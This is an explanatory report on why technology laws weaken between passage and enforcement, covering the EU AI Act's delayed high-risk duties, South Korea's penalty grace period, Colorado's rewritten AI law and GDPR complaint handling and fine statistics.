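# Why technology statutes get diluted between enactment and enforcement

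## What lies between passing a technology law and enforcing it?

Technology statutes place duties on organisations that build, sell or run digital systems, and on people who misuse them. Data protection law governs how personal information is handled, cybercrime law punishes acts such as breaking into computers, and platform law covers social networks, search engines and app stores. Since the early 2020s, legislatures have also passed laws on artificial intelligence. The European Union has passed an especially large set of technology statutes, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act for online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, individual states have passed much of the comparable law.

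After a legislature passes a technology law and before any company pays a fine under it, ministers, regulators, standards bodies, investigators and judges all make decisions that can reduce what the law achieves. Governments often plan poorly for this period. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) found that only about a third of EU member states identify and assess possible enforcement mechanisms when they design major rules, a share that has barely changed since 2017. Even fewer estimate how far people and companies will comply. Fourteen of the 27 require officials to set out how they will later judge whether a major new statute is meeting its goals.

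### From enactment to collection

| Stage | Who decides | How a duty can lose force |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Legislature | None yet: the text as passed is the baseline |
| Commencement (the date on which a duty, or the power to enforce it, begins to apply) | Legislature, through dates in the statute; sometimes a minister | Postponement; a duty that starts before anyone can punish a breach |
| Detailed rules and guidance | Government departments, regulators, standards bodies | Narrow definitions, high thresholds, late or missing guidance |
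| Detection | Complainants, researchers, journalists, whistleblowers, the regulator's own monitors | A breach that nobody outside the company sees |
| Investigation | Regulator, police or prosecutor | No case, or an early closure |
| Proof | Investigators, who gather evidence; the regulator or court, which weighs it | Missing records; evidence inside the company or abroad |
| Decision | Regulator's leadership, judge or jury | A settlement, or a finding on a minor point only |
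| Penalty | Usually the same body, up to a legal maximum | A sum far below the maximum |
| Appeal | Courts | Annulment, reduction, years of delay |
| Collection | Regulator, treasury or court officers | Insolvency, or assets out of reach |

Real cases do not always follow this order. Guidance may come out after the law takes effect, a company may challenge a rule in court before any regulator has applied it, and a settlement can end a case at almost any point. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets affected people sue without waiting for a public authority, so the regulator is not the only one who decides whether to bring a case.

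Many years can pass between a technology law's passage and its enforcement. The GDPR became law in 2016 and began to apply in 2018, but resolving a complaint under it can take much longer. In *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation*, a survey of EU enforcement problems, the think tank Centre for Future Generations considered a GDPR complaint against OpenAI over false statements generated by its chatbot. It warned that a result might take another ten years if the complaint went the way of the one that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems made against Facebook in 2013.

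### What counts as dilution

A statute is diluted if it comes to require less, or achieve less in practice, after a legislature passes it, whether or not the change is desirable. An amendment can reduce what the statute requires, for example by exempting small firms. Regulators can also achieve less under the same text because they lack money or lose in court.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what regulated parties do. It is distinct from dilution, and one can grow while the other shrinks. If half of all companies ignore a duty and the legislature then repeals it, the repeal dilutes the law but closes the gap, because the companies are no longer violating a requirement.

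The definition of dilution excludes bargaining over a bill, so a bill that loses its strongest clause in committee becomes a weak law rather than a diluted one. In political science, *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) similarly dates implementation from when a legislature has passed a law and committed funds to it. By that standard, a statute whose budget never arrives has not reached implementation, but it still counts as diluted here because it secures less than its text provides for.

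A law can also become less effective because technology changes. A rule written for desktop software may not cover phone apps, so its protection shrinks even if every official applies it faithfully. This differs from dilution, which involves a choice or failure between enactment and enforcement in dealing with conduct the statute does cover.

Correcting an overbroad statute is harder to distinguish from diluting it, because both reduce what the law requires. Suppose a law obliges companies to report every misdirected email as a data breach, and the legislature later limits the duty to breaches likely to harm someone. Calling this change a correction implies that the lost requirement was not worth having, and people who agree that the law now requires less may well disagree about that.

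Reading statutes is not enough to measure the gap between enactment and enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that legal form and practical force diverged in Japan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. It did not determine whether the bodies that are supposed to receive companies' reports do receive them, or whether anything happens as a result, and left both questions to fieldwork.

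### Duties and standards of proof

How easily a duty loses force depends partly on its type. An outcome duty requires a company to bring about a result or prevent one, such as a data breach. Failure tends to leave visible traces, such as stolen records for sale, but the result alone seldom determines whether the company is liable, because many such duties require only appropriate care and a skilled attacker can defeat a careful company.

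A process duty requires a company to follow a procedure, such as assessing risks before it releases a product. An inspector can immediately see whether the assessment exists, but its quality is open to dispute, and a thin document may pass if nobody has defined what a thorough one looks like. The Centre for Future Generations pointed to this problem in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Both laws call for assessments that include risks to human rights, but neither came with clear guidance on how to do them.

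A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report something, and to do so truthfully. If the law sets a publication date, anyone can see when a company misses it. A false statement is much harder to catch without access to the company's internal records, and an unreported incident may leave no trace outside the company.

The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, also affects enforcement. Criminal courts in English-speaking countries convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts there generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so evidence that makes a breach 70 percent likely would be enough for a civil claim but not for a conviction. Regulatory fines in Europe are not formally criminal convictions, but the large ones are severe enough that judges expect firm evidence and give companies some of the protections of a criminal defendant.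 The burden of proof can help regulators, however, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance, so a missing record may itself count against them.

### Why practice departs from the text

Scholars noticed the problem long before computers. The phrase "law in books and law in action" comes from a 1910 article by Roscoe Pound, an American jurist who later became dean of Harvard Law School. *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, the article's French translation, begins with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn, who try to dig a tunnel with knives because prisoners in books always use knives. When this fails, Tom picks up a pickaxe and goes on calling it a knife. Pound thought courts had long treated awkward rules the same way, keeping the wording but changing what they did in practice. He accepted that judges sometimes repaired a plain injustice by doing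 so.

Pound blamed the gap between law on the books and law in practice on legal thinking cut off from social change, on rigid legislation, and on slow, costly and complicated administration. He spent most of the article on legal thinking and only a few sentences on administration. An account of technology statutes should probably focus mostly on administration and only briefly on legal thinking.

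In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials who deal with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They are supposed to treat each case on its merits but have far too many cases to do so. They cope by inventing routines that "effectively become the public policies they carry out", so policy can change without an order from the top. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, gives the examples of rationing resources, screening applicants and rubber-stamping forms.

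A case officer in a data protection authority, who has more complaints than time to handle them, is in a similar position. However, the clients Lipsky described were often poor and had little choice but to accept what the office gave them. A technology regulator may face a company with more lawyers than the regulator has staff, and an overworked official has good reason to prefer cases that will not be contested.

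Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, in *Implementation* (1973), put the difficulty into arithmetic. They had followed a federal job-creation programme in Oakland, California, which began with money and goodwill and produced few jobs. Their explanation was the sheer number of separate agreements that the programme needed. If 70 agreements are all necessary, each is independent of the others, and each has a 95 percent chance, the chance of getting all of them is

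0.95^70 ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 percent. The odds drop below one half at the fourteenth agreement. Nobody has to oppose the programme for this to happen.

Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements are not independent and that a refusal need not be final. Officials can ask again, bundle several consents into one negotiation, or use early support to win over the hesitant. If each of the 70 agreements has a 95 percent chance of success and gets a second try at the same odds, its chance rises to 99.75 percent, and the whole programme has about an 84 percent chance of going through. If the 70 are instead bundled into ten packages at 95 percent each, with no second tries, the programme's chance is about 60 percent. Another of Bowen's tactics was to reduce the policy itself so that fewer people have grounds to object, which helps the programme survive but dilutes it.

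Alexander (1989) re-examined the model, found no empirical basis for its probabilities, and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. The 3 percent therefore illustrates how small losses compound and is not a forecast for any statute. Both sides can also try again during enforcement, since a regulator can reopen a file and a company can appeal.

### What a fine is worth in advance

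The same kind of multiplication applies to a company deciding whether to comply. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a breach ends in payment. In *Crime and punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as separate choices for a government, which influences the chance through its spending on police and courts.

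Take a fine of 100 million euros. Suppose that a breach has a 0.2 chance of detection, that a detected breach has a 0.3 chance of investigation, that investigators prove half of their cases, and that a fine has a 0.7 chance of surviving appeal. If the regulator then collects every surviving fine, the expected penalty is

100 million × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.1 million euros.

These probabilities are invented to illustrate the incentive. Actual fine rates under the GDPR differ widely between countries, and courts have annulled some large technology fines. Under the invented probabilities, a company that stood to gain 10 million euros from the breach would still profit on average, and the fine would have to reach about 476 million euros to cancel the gain.

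If nothing else changes, doubling the fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the detection rate. It also costs far less, since a legislature can double a maximum fine with one vote, while detection takes staff. This may be part of why statutes with very large maximum fines so often come with small enforcement budgets. But a company facing a larger fine will spend more on fighting it, and judges may examine the evidence more closely, so a higher maximum can lower the chances that a violation is proved and that the penalty survives appeal.

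The formula leaves out several factors. An investigation brings legal fees and takes up managers' time even if it ends without a penalty, and news of it can drive away customers or investors. An order to delete data or withdraw a product may harm a company more than any fine. Many firms also comply out of habit or conviction, without doing the calculation. Delay, however, weakens the incentive to comply. For a company that discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, 2.1 million euros payable in six years is equivalent to about 1.3 million today.

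### Does the law simply lag behind technology?

Commentators often attribute the weakness of technology law to a "pacing problem", without mentioning enforcement. They argue that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, so a rule is out of date before anyone can apply it. The Centre for Future Generations accepts part of this and gives a good example. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, lawmakers took technical specifications out of the main text and left them to later standards and a code of practice.

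In *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ido Sivan-Sevilla attributes the failure of tech regulation to misaligned interests, a hostile political and economic environment, and unequal power and capacity between regulators and companies. Sivan-Sevilla, who teaches computer science and public policy at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the University of Maryland, thinks it is too simple to say that law changes more slowly than technology.

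According to the essay, a technology rule can be weakened at every stage of its life. Vague wording lets companies choose the reading that suits them. The advertising industry, for example, turned the GDPR's consent requirement into a standard practice that a Belgian court eventually rejected. Outsiders cannot see enough to check compliance, and Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Many rules threaten the way companies earn their money, so companies have a lasting reason to comply as little as possible, and regulators without enough staff or expertise end up relying on their goodwill. Even a regulator that finds violations may hesitate to act, as the UK data protection authority did after inspecting the digital advertising industry. Entrenched products and business models then make any alternative look too expensive.

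This essay presents an argument without measurements, and it does not weigh its six factors against each other. Better support comes from Sivan-Sevilla's earlier research, described in *To Save Society from Digital Tech* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). The French data protection authority looked for violations on its own initiative and punished them strictly, while its Bulgarian counterpart monitored passively and was slow to act. Both applied the GDPR to much the same technology in the same years, so the speed of innovation cannot explain the difference between them. The data are incomplete, since only 18 of 31 regulators replied to requests made over more than a year, and the contrast does not prove that a well-funded authority could keep up with a fast-moving industry.

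The effects of rapid technological change and limited enforcement capacity are also hard to separate. The AI Act was rewritten before enactment, so the rewriting was not dilution, but it moved much of the detail into documents that specialists would write later, and many of those specialists work for companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's enforcement depends on the authorities' staff and expertise, and finds the shortage worst for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and are among the newest products the Act has to cover. For these systems, rapid change weakens enforcement by making expertise scarce. If pace alone were the cause, results should be much better for rules whose subject has hardly changed, such as the decades-old offence of breaking into a computer.

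## Why do duties start late or narrower than they were passed?

A law can lose force before officials can apply it. The legislature can postpone its start or rewrite its duties, and a government can let the duties begin without yet imposing fines. The bodies that write technical standards may run late, which gives a reason to postpone the law. A higher level of government may threaten to override it. Each of these has happened to at least one of the AI laws that the EU, Colorado and South Korea passed in 2024.

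### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The most demanding ones apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or granting credit. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products.

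The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards to supply the tests and measurements. Providers don't have to follow an official standard, but those that do are legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a provider has to work out its own method and be ready to defend it.

Preparations fell behind almost everywhere. According to Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*, the two bodies writing the standards missed their 2025 deadline, and many member states failed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission missed its legal deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Member states also had to set up contact points by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,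 published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year postponement. The European Commission at first promised to keep to the timetable, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay. It wrote that compliance could become significantly more expensive because the authorities, assessment bodies and standards were not ready on time. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they saw as a rollback of rights.

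CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, or twelve months after for products. The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made those the actual start dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the length of the delay no longer depends on the missing standards that justified it. The duties for stand-alone systems, for example, will start in December 2027 whether the standards come out early that year or are late again.

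The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, made these changes. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then the August deadline was still law, so a cautious company had to keep preparing for duties whose start date was about to change.

| Duty | Start under the 2024 Act | Start after the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
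| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

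The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. Providers and business users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A new definition of "safety component" excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, so fewer systems count as high-risk. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into separate rules by August 2028.

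In the regulation, lawmakers justify the change to the staff-training duty by citing the burden on small firms and doubts that one strict rule suits every company. Late standards cannot explain this change, because the duty had applied since February 2025 and needed no standard. Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent.

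For some systems the delay may last much longer than 16 months. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems, but the later start gives providers of stand-alone systems another 16 months to qualify for the exemption.

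### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government suspended the fines. The act's requirements include labeling AI output that people could mistake for reality. Failure to label can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. When the government published the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, it promised companies a grace period of at least a year for fines, and support during that time.

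The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is also deferring investigations, except in exceptional cases. That probably matters more than the lack of fines, since a large company would hardly notice a fine of 30 million won. Without investigations, the ministry learns little about who complies, so it will have poor evidence when it decides whether to extend the grace period.

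IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical analysis from an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The text of the law has not changed, but the expected penalty for most companies is close to zero during the grace period. The EU made a similar choice for general-purpose AI models, whose providers had duties for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. In Korea's defence, the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that many practical problems remained after nearly 13 months of preparation.

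### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law required developers of these systems and the "deployers" that used them to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which includes treating people worse because of their race or sex. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and the duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

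Governor Jared Polis signed the AI law despite reservations, and lawmakers and the technology industry agreed to work on changes before it took effect, but they failed to agree on any in the 2025 regular session. In August Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall, and added the AI law to the agenda. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the industry seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. The law's main author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, gave up on a compromise and settled for delaying the start date to 30 June 2026. Almost all the votes against the delay came from Democrats, some of whom accused their colleagues of giving in to the technology lobby.

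Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* noted that the delay was supposed to give lawmakers time to amend the law. Companies therefore had notice that the duties might change again, and little reason to start on the expensive ones. In March 2026 a working group set up by Polis proposed substantial changes. Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

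The replacement law removed the duty of care against discrimination, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that regrets the loss. The new law consists largely of disclosure duties and rights for individuals. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must tell people that it uses an automated decision-making system and, within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, describe the system's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

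These duties are due to start on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. The attorney general was still revising the detailed rules in October 2026. A cover letter to the interim draft of 6 October told businesses that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

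It is debatable whether the rewrite was a correction. The Miami Herald reported that both the industry and groups that want to regulate AI had criticized the 2024 rules, but criticism from those groups does not show that they wanted the duties removed.

### The federal order against state AI laws

While Colorado was reconsidering its law, the federal government began to act against it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a federal policy of light regulation. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Congress can override one by statute, which it has not done for AI, and a court can strike one down. The order therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the burdensome ones, and authorised threats to withhold federal funds.

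Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) gives 11 March 2026 as the Commerce Department's deadline. The task force existed by then, at least on paper, since the attorney general had written to Justice Department staff about it on 9 January. Colorado's was the only state law the order specifically mentioned. On 9 April xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcome between groups, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* argues that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

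No judge has ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April (HR Dive, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could also delay the replacement law, although the provisions xAI mainly attacked are gone.

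Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the rewrite to both federal scrutiny and Governor Polis's doubts. The dates suggest the doubts came first. Polis had reservations in 2024 and supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The legislature voted for the first delay four months before the executive order, and the working group's proposal preceded the lawsuit. Federal pressure may still have hurried lawmakers who had failed to agree for two years, and may help explain why they removed the duty of care entirely.

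The order has had less visible effect in other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, eight days after the order, though the state amended the law in March 2026. California has also kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes new laws on automated dismissals, AI auditing and chatbots for children. The chatbot law lets injured children sue. Federal criticism of Colorado continued even after the state retreated. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out Colorado's law, two months after its repeal.

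### Does delay help companies comply or reward them for waiting?

Supporters of delay argue that it keeps a law from requiring what nobody can yet do. The EU case partly supports them, because public bodies missed their own deadlines and a company could not have written the missing standards itself. But the argument is weaker for some duties than for others. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to assess them. The shortage of assessment bodies therefore did not stop a provider of hiring software from complying, and the provider could have documented its product and begun managing its risks without a standard.

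The argument is weaker for Colorado. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that the attorney general could choose whether to write detailed rules under the 2024 law but must write them under the new one. The new law has therefore made companies more dependent on official documents, which were still in draft less than three months before the start date.

Critics reply that delay rewards firms for not preparing. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised employers that had been preparing for June 2026 to shift their plans to the new law, which no longer requires impact assessments. Any employer that had already paid for those assessments gained no legal advantage over competitors that had waited.

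Each time a legislature rewrites a law before it starts, companies have reason to raise their estimate of *p*, the chance that the next duty will be abolished before its deadline. A higher *p* makes it more attractive to delay preparing. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing costs a company $1 million, and that if it waits and the duty starts on time, last-minute work and the risk of a fine cost it an extra $500,000. On average, waiting saves *p* × $1 million and costs (1 − *p*) × $500,000, so the company comes out ahead by waiting whenever *p* is above one third. If the regulator promises leniency and the extra cost falls to $200,000, that threshold drops to one sixth. A postponement without repeal saves much less, because the company still has to pay later.

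Records of what companies had done by the old deadlines would help show which of the two explanations fits better. If missing standards were the obstacle, companies should have finished the work that does not depend on standards, such as listing their AI systems and keeping records, and stopped at the technical tests. Companies that had not listed their systems were probably waiting for a delay. It would also support the critics if companies rushed to put high-risk systems on sale shortly before December 2027 so that those systems escape the duties.

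Most of the EU's transparency duties started on time, which makes them a partial comparison. An alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, written after those duties had begun, described the Commission's final guidelines as recent. Even so, the first published list of signatories to the accompanying code of practice included more than 180 organisations. Signing a code does not prove compliance, and labelling AI output is easier than assessing a high-risk system, but the number of signatories suggests that companies can prepare even when guidance is late.

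Further requests for delay will also help distinguish the two explanations. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for another year in Colorado even though the duties had shrunk. The state had not yet issued its final rules, however, so the request fits either explanation. In the EU, if the standards are ready well before December 2027 and companies still ask for a postponement, the lack of standards was probably not their main difficulty.

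## How do budgets and case handling decide which data protection breaches are pursued?

Unlike the AI laws of 2024, the GDPR took effect on schedule, on 25 May 2018, and regulators could issue fines from that day. Its main duties are still in force, and it has weakened mostly in case handling, because regulators receive far more complaints than they fully investigate. Every country that applies the GDPR has its own regulator, and Germany has 18, so what happens to a complaint depends heavily on which office handles it.

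### From complaint to decision

People can complain to the regulator where they live, where they work or where the alleged breach took place. If the case is purely domestic, that regulator handles it alone. If a company operates in several EU countries, or its conduct substantially affects people in several, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and Luxembourg's regulator is the lead authority for Amazon.

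The legal scholars Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design*, describe how a cross-border case then proceeds:

1. The regulator that received the complaint passes it to the lead authority, which decides what to investigate and gathers the facts.
2. The lead authority writes a draft decision and sends it to the other regulators concerned, such as those in countries with many affected users.
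3. Those regulators can object. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned", which means showing that the draft would put people's rights or the free flow of data at significant risk.
4. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it revises the draft. If it rejects them, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.
5. The Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds every regulator involved.
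6. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's.

Complainants have little influence over how cases are handled. They have no guaranteed right to take part in the lead authority's proceedings, and they can sue that authority only in its own country. The campaign group noyb, chaired by Max Schrems, collected examples of national obstacles in *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). The French and Swedish regulators did not treat complainants as parties to their own cases, and in Poland complainants had to travel to Warsaw and photograph their files with a phone.

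### Where cases wait or end early

A case can stall before anyone investigates it. Regulators first have to agree on which of them will lead, and the lead authority may check again whether the complaint is admissible. Gentile and Lynskey cite reports that the Irish regulator asked for more information about complaints that its Norwegian and Czech counterparts had already accepted. Disputes between regulators add further delay. The European Data Protection Board normally has one or two months to decide, but that period starts only when the file is complete, and its staff took six weeks on average to check that it was.

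For an official review of the GDPR, the EDPB (2023) counted 1,436 draft decisions between May 2018 and early November 2023, of which 990 led to final decisions. Ireland, which critics often accuse of inaction, issued 382 of the drafts, more than any other country. The EDPB (2026) later reported 572 final decisions in 2025 alone, about three times the earlier yearly average. In these totals, a major ruling against a platform counts the same as the dismissal of a minor complaint.

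In the 20 countries that supplied figures in 2023, the average time to close a complaint ranged from 2 months in Spain to 18 in Romania, and was 5.5 in Ireland. These averages cover only closed complaints, so a case that has been open for five years does not affect them. Of noyb's more than 800 cases, 85.9 percent were still undecided in 2023, and more than 58 percent had waited longer than 18 months. Regulators had made a legal finding in only 3.9 percent. noyb often brings test cases against large companies, so its experience is probably worse than that of most complainants.

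About 6 percent of noyb's cases ended in a settlement or withdrawal. In an amicable settlement, a company might hand over data it had withheld, after which the complainant drops the case. This can help the complainant sooner than a formal decision would, and it saves the regulator money. Some scholars also believe regulators change companies' conduct more by working with them than by punishing them.

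Gentile and Lynskey argue that if the lead authority settles a cross-border complaint before writing a draft decision, the other regulators never get the chance to object. The complainant also loses a finding that could have supported a claim for damages. Gentile and Lynskey doubt that lead authorities may settle cross-border complaints this way, because the GDPR mentions amicable settlement only in a non-binding passage about local cases.

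### How many cases end in a fine?

The best-known measure of GDPR enforcement comes from noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which analyzed EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023. On average, 1.3 percent of cases, including both complaints and investigations that regulators opened themselves, ended in a fine. The table lists the countries with the highest and lowest rates. It also shows budget changes from the EDPB's 2023 review, whose 2024 figures were forecasts, and fines from the EDPB's latest annual report.

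| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Budget change, 2020–2024 | Fines in 2025 | Total value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | +6% | 542 | €0.47 million |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | +100% | 81 | €0.78 million |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | +130% | 13 | €0.09 million |
| Greece | 2.65% | −15% | 24 | €1.6 million |
| Croatia | 2.54% | +33% | 13 | €6.7 million |
| Ireland | 0.26% | +64% | 4 | €530.8 million |
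| Sweden | 0.25% | +58% | 3 | €0.02 million |
| Finland | 0.21% | +31% | 3 | €3.8 million |
| Poland | 0.18% | +84% | 32 | €15.3 million |
| France | 0.10% | +39% | 84 | €486.9 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | +62% | 4 | €1.2 million |

A regulator that issues few fines may still have dealt with the other cases. Some complaints have no merit, and some companies comply as soon as a regulator writes to them. Regulators can also reprimand a company, order it to comply or ban it from using the data. In Spain, noyb counted 378 fines and 15,128 complaints in 2022, a ratio of 2.5 percent, but the Spanish regulator told the Board that it had used its corrective powers in 774 decisions that year. Roughly half of those decisions therefore probably imposed something other than a fine. Such measures explain less of the gap in the Netherlands, where the regulator reported only 17 corrective decisions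 of any kind in 2022. Companies may have complied informally in some of the remaining Dutch cases, but the statistics do not record this.

National law also affects how often breaches lead to fines. Danish regulators cannot impose GDPR fines and have to ask a court to impose them. Slovenia's regulator could not issue fines under the GDPR until its parliament passed the necessary legislation in 2023.

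Countries count cases differently. In the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021), the Swedish regulator reported 53 domestic cases for 2019 because it counted only formal investigations, although it had received 3,292 complaints. The Dutch regulator reported 26,895 cases for the same year. noyb's analysis extends to 2023 and defines a case more narrowly, but such differences make any ranking of countries unreliable.

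Nor does the rate take account of the size of fines. The average Slovak fine in 2025 was about €865, and the average Irish one about €133 million. Multiplying these averages by noyb's fine rates gives a rough expected penalty per case:

Slovakia: 0.0684 × €865 ≈ €59

Ireland: 0.0026 × €133 million ≈ €345,000

The calculation mixes different years, and nearly all of the Irish figure comes from one €530 million fine against TikTok for transferring users' data to China. Large Irish fines also remain unpaid while companies appeal, and a fine is worth less if it is never collected. Still, a large platform risks more from Ireland's rare fines than from Slovakia's frequent small ones. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, Ireland and France together accounted for about 89 percent of the value of all GDPR fines in 2025.

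The rate can also mislead about how strict a regulator is. Bulgaria's rate is about 40 times France's, although Sivan-Sevilla found the French regulator stricter.

noyb argues that the low rate is peculiar to data protection, and points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022. The comparison is not quite fair, because a speed camera produces the evidence automatically. noyb has a stronger point about simple violations. A regulator could handle an unanswered request for personal data, or an unlawful cookie banner, almost as routinely as a speeding offence.

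### Lack of money or lack of will?

Regulators mostly blame a shortage of resources. In the EDPB's 2021 overview, 82 percent of them called their budgets insufficient and 86 percent said the same of their staffing. The Dutch regulator said a lack of resources had kept it from handling every complaint it closed in reasonable time or to a satisfactory standard. Two years later most regulators still reported a shortage, and 57 percent said they lacked the means to do their part in cross-border cases. Regulators cited more complaints, more court challenges and new tasks under other digital laws. Ireland reported 200 staff for cross-border work, while most countries reported fewer than ten.

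noyb replies that budgets rose by up to 130 percent between 2020 and 2024 and that fines did not follow. In its view regulators lack the will to confront large companies. Its main example is the Netherlands, where the budget grew by 62 percent. The Dutch regulator had almost €37 million to spend in 2023 and imposed fines of €1.98 million.

The 130 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is for Cyprus, whose regulator had a budget of only about €556,000 in 2020. noyb also compares budgets up to 2024 with fines up to 2023, but new money takes time to produce decisions. A regulator must first recruit staff, and their first large cases may last for years. The Dutch regulator's staff grew by 13 percent between 2020 and 2023, from 184 to 208, far less than its budget was due to grow by 2024.

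Budget growth explains little of the difference in fine rates between countries. In the table, the five countries with the highest fine rates increased their budgets by 51 percent on average, and the six with the lowest rates by 56 percent. Slovakia and Greece fined often even though their budgets grew little or fell. But many of their fines were small, and a small fine on a local business takes much less work than a case against Meta. A regulator can therefore raise its fine rate without much extra work by choosing easy cases.

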